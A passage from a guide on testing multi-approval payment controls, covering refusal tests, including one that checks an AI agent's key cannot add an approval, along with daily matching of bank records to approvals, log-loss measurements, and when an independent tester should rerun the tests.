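| **Agent key at the approval endpoint.** One person approves, then the agent's key tries to add the second approval. | The endpoint rejects the call, and the payment stays pending | The reply, and the list of approvals before and after |
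| **Approval service unreachable.** Two people approve, then the tester disconnects the service. | Error, approval_service_unavailable | Proof of the disconnection and the reply |
| **Direct calls.** The tester sends an unapproved payment through every route on the company's list. | Every route refuses it, unless a written exemption covers it | One reply per route, with the key used |

For every test, the tester should also save the time, the software version, the approval rule in force and the simulator's list of instructions. That list should contain no instruction for the refused payment. A reply of "refused" does not prove that no instruction was sent, because a faulty release service could send one and then return an error.

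Gong and colleagues offer a longer checklist of 13 fields, including the exact payment, the policy version, the decision and an explicit entry when nothing was executed. Their independent control plane filled in all 13 fields, while the agent that could execute actions directly filled in 38.5% of them. These results measure only whether the evidence exists, because a complete record can still contain false entries.

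The system also has to refuse for the intended reason. Jing's tests at first produced several plausible but wrong results because some commands never reached the agent, a missing setting caused a "path not found" error, and the test program counted ordinary words in replies as refusals. A tester can catch such mistakes by checking the reason code, then removing the fault and trying again. In the first test, for example, the payment should go out once the treasurer adds the second approval.

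A fault introduced deliberately in a test can also stop working, as one did after a change to Jing's software. The share of faults that ended in a refusal fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, although the system had not become less safe. The tester therefore needs proof that the approval service was disconnected.

Two further tests need more than one request:

- Release an approved payment, then try to use its approvals for an identical one. The system should refuse the second payment.
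- Send 20 release requests for one approved payment at the same moment. The simulator should receive a single instruction.

The simultaneous test is worth running many times, because a race condition may appear only occasionally.

The Serious Fraud Office also recommends confirming that nobody can override or bypass segregation of duties under pressure or coercion. The company can test part of this by having a director order an IT administrator to release an unapproved payment in the test system. The administrator then tries everything his normal permissions allow. Planted errors instead test whether approvers notice a bad payment.

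### Defects found by running the software

Jing's tests found four defects that design review had missed. Two were the approval faults described earlier: approvals did not cover the file about to run, and some worked more than once. The others were the undefined variable and a log that lost records. The summary figures did not show the undefined variable or the reusable approvals.

This is a good reason to run end-to-end tests, but it does little to justify skipping design review. Jing did not compare the two methods. An automatic code checker would probably have flagged the undefined variable. A review can also reveal a payment path that no test covers.

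### Matching the bank statement to the approvals

The refusal tests cover only the routes that the company has listed. The daily comparison with the bank's records can find others. It has five steps:

1. Get the list of settled outgoing payments for every account directly from each bank or payment provider.
2. Find the release record for each one, and compare the payee's account, amount, currency and date.
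3. Recompute the payment digest and check the signatures on the approvals. Count only eligible people other than the maker whose approvals were valid at release.
4. Assign each set of approvals to one settled payment, so that a duplicate cannot share it.
5. Investigate every payment that has fewer than k valid approvals.

Suppose 5,000 payments settle in October, all of them need two approvals, and 4,988 match. The company investigates the other 12 and finds these causes:

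| Payments | Cause | Did the control fail? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The bank shortened the payment reference, and staff found the approvals by hand | No |
| 3 | Emergency overrides had two approvals in a separate record | No |
| 2 | The release service accepted an expired approval | Yes |
| 1 | The release service sent an approved payment again after a crash | Yes |
| 1 | An old payroll script paid through its own bank key | Yes |

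Four payments therefore left without two valid approvals of their own, although the match rate was 99.76%. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite occasional deviations. That is reasonable for a control that people carry out, but a release service that lets even one unapproved payment through has a fault. The PCAOB also judges a weakness by what could reasonably happen. The payroll script could have sent any amount up to the limits on its key and account, so it is a serious problem even if its one payment was a correct salary.

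The Serious Fraud Office suggests reviewing a sample of completed requests. A random sample of 60 from these 5,000 payments would have only about a 5% chance of including any of the four bad ones. Software can compare all 5,000, so the company has little reason to rely on a sample. A sample drawn from the approval system could not include the payroll script's payment, because that system has no record of it.

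If a payment might be theft, the company should contact the bank immediately, while it may still be possible to stop or recover it. Other mismatches can wait longer, but someone must be responsible for resolving them. When a service was paid for but not delivered, Gong and colleagues' prototype kept the case open and recorded its age, when to escalate it and who could write it off. The same record would work for an unmatched payment.

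Matching will not reveal a false invoice that two people honestly approved, or one person who used two approvers' logins.

### Why an application log is not enough

The accounting system's log does not record the payroll script's payment because the script never used that system. Storing a digest of the log elsewhere would not help. Gong and colleagues point out that a digest exposes later changes to a log but not records that were never written.

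An intruder may also change the log. At Bangladesh Bank, the malware could delete records of outgoing transfers and alter balances and printed copies, according to researchers quoted in Fortune's *These Cyber Thieves Hacked the Heart of the Global Financial System* (2016). Swift (2016) later announced daily reports based on its own records, which customers receive through a separate channel in case attackers have altered their local data. But these reports give totals, such as by currency, country and counterparty bank (Swift, *Frequently asked questions about Daily Validation Reports*). A stolen £40,000 might not stand out in a daily total of £3 million, so the reports do not replace matching individual payments.

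Logs can lose records without an attacker. Jing measured this by having several programs write to the same log at once:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost before locking | Records lost after locking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The tests also left 12 damaged lines. Jing fixed the fault by making each program lock the file, write its record in one piece and wait for the computer to save it to disk. The log then lost nothing in five repetitions at each level, although each write took about 4.5 times as long.

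The log had been complete when Jing ran the test cases one at a time, so a company that tests one payment at a time could miss the same fault. The program that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning. A company can test its own log by having eight programs submit 1,000 numbered requests each at the same time, then checking that the log contains 8,000 readable records with no number missing.

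Jing's percentages come from one computer and a log kept in a text file, so they do not predict losses in other systems. A payment system that records approvals in a well-configured database should lose far fewer records. But if the log of the 5,000 October payments lost records at the two-program rate, about 483 payments would have no log entry, and the payroll script's payment would be hard to find among them.

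### Who should run the tests, and when

The tester should be someone who did not build the release service and cannot make or approve real payments. For its yearly assessments, Swift accepts an independent internal department, such as internal audit, or an outside assessor. The furniture company could ask an outside accountant to run the tests with a developer's help. The accountant should choose some of the test payments and personally read the simulator's list.

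If the company buys its payment software, an auditor's report on the vendor may replace some tests. Under the PCAOB's standard, a report that only describes the vendor's controls is not evidence that they work, so it must also include tests and their results. The results may depend on settings that the company has to turn on, such as approval for API payments, and the company has to check those itself.

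A reasonable schedule is to run the automated refusal tests before every software release and match the bank records every day. The independent tester can run the full set of tests and review everyone's permissions every quarter, or once a year if the company makes few payments. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year to make them less predictable.

Some changes should trigger a rerun before the company uses them for real payments:

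| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| New API endpoint, including one added by a vendor | A direct call with an unapproved payment |
| New API key, or new permissions for an old one | Calls to the approval endpoint and every payment endpoint |
| New payment type | The full set for that type |
| New agent, or a new tool for an existing one | The agent-key and maker-approval tests, and direct calls through every tool it can use |
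| Changed approval rule, approver list or login recovery | The tests for k − 1 approvals, a duplicate approver and the maker approving |
| Changed release service, database or bank connection | The full set, including simultaneous requests |

A new payment type can make a control ineffective even if the control's code has not changed. The PCAOB gives the example of an automated control designed for positive amounts, which stops working when negative amounts appear. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they confirm that the control has not changed and that the company still restricts and tests changes to its programs. But the control may also depend on stored data, which for the release service includes the approver list and payment limits, so editing either of these counts as a change to the control.

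The signed statement should specify what the evidence covers. It might read: "Between 1 July and 30 September, all 14 known routes rejected unapproved payments in our tests of version 3.2. Of 15,020 settled payments that needed two approvals, all but the four listed below had them." If the company cannot yet explain one of the four, the statement should list it as unresolved, and nobody should declare the control working until the company knows how that payment went out without two approvals.
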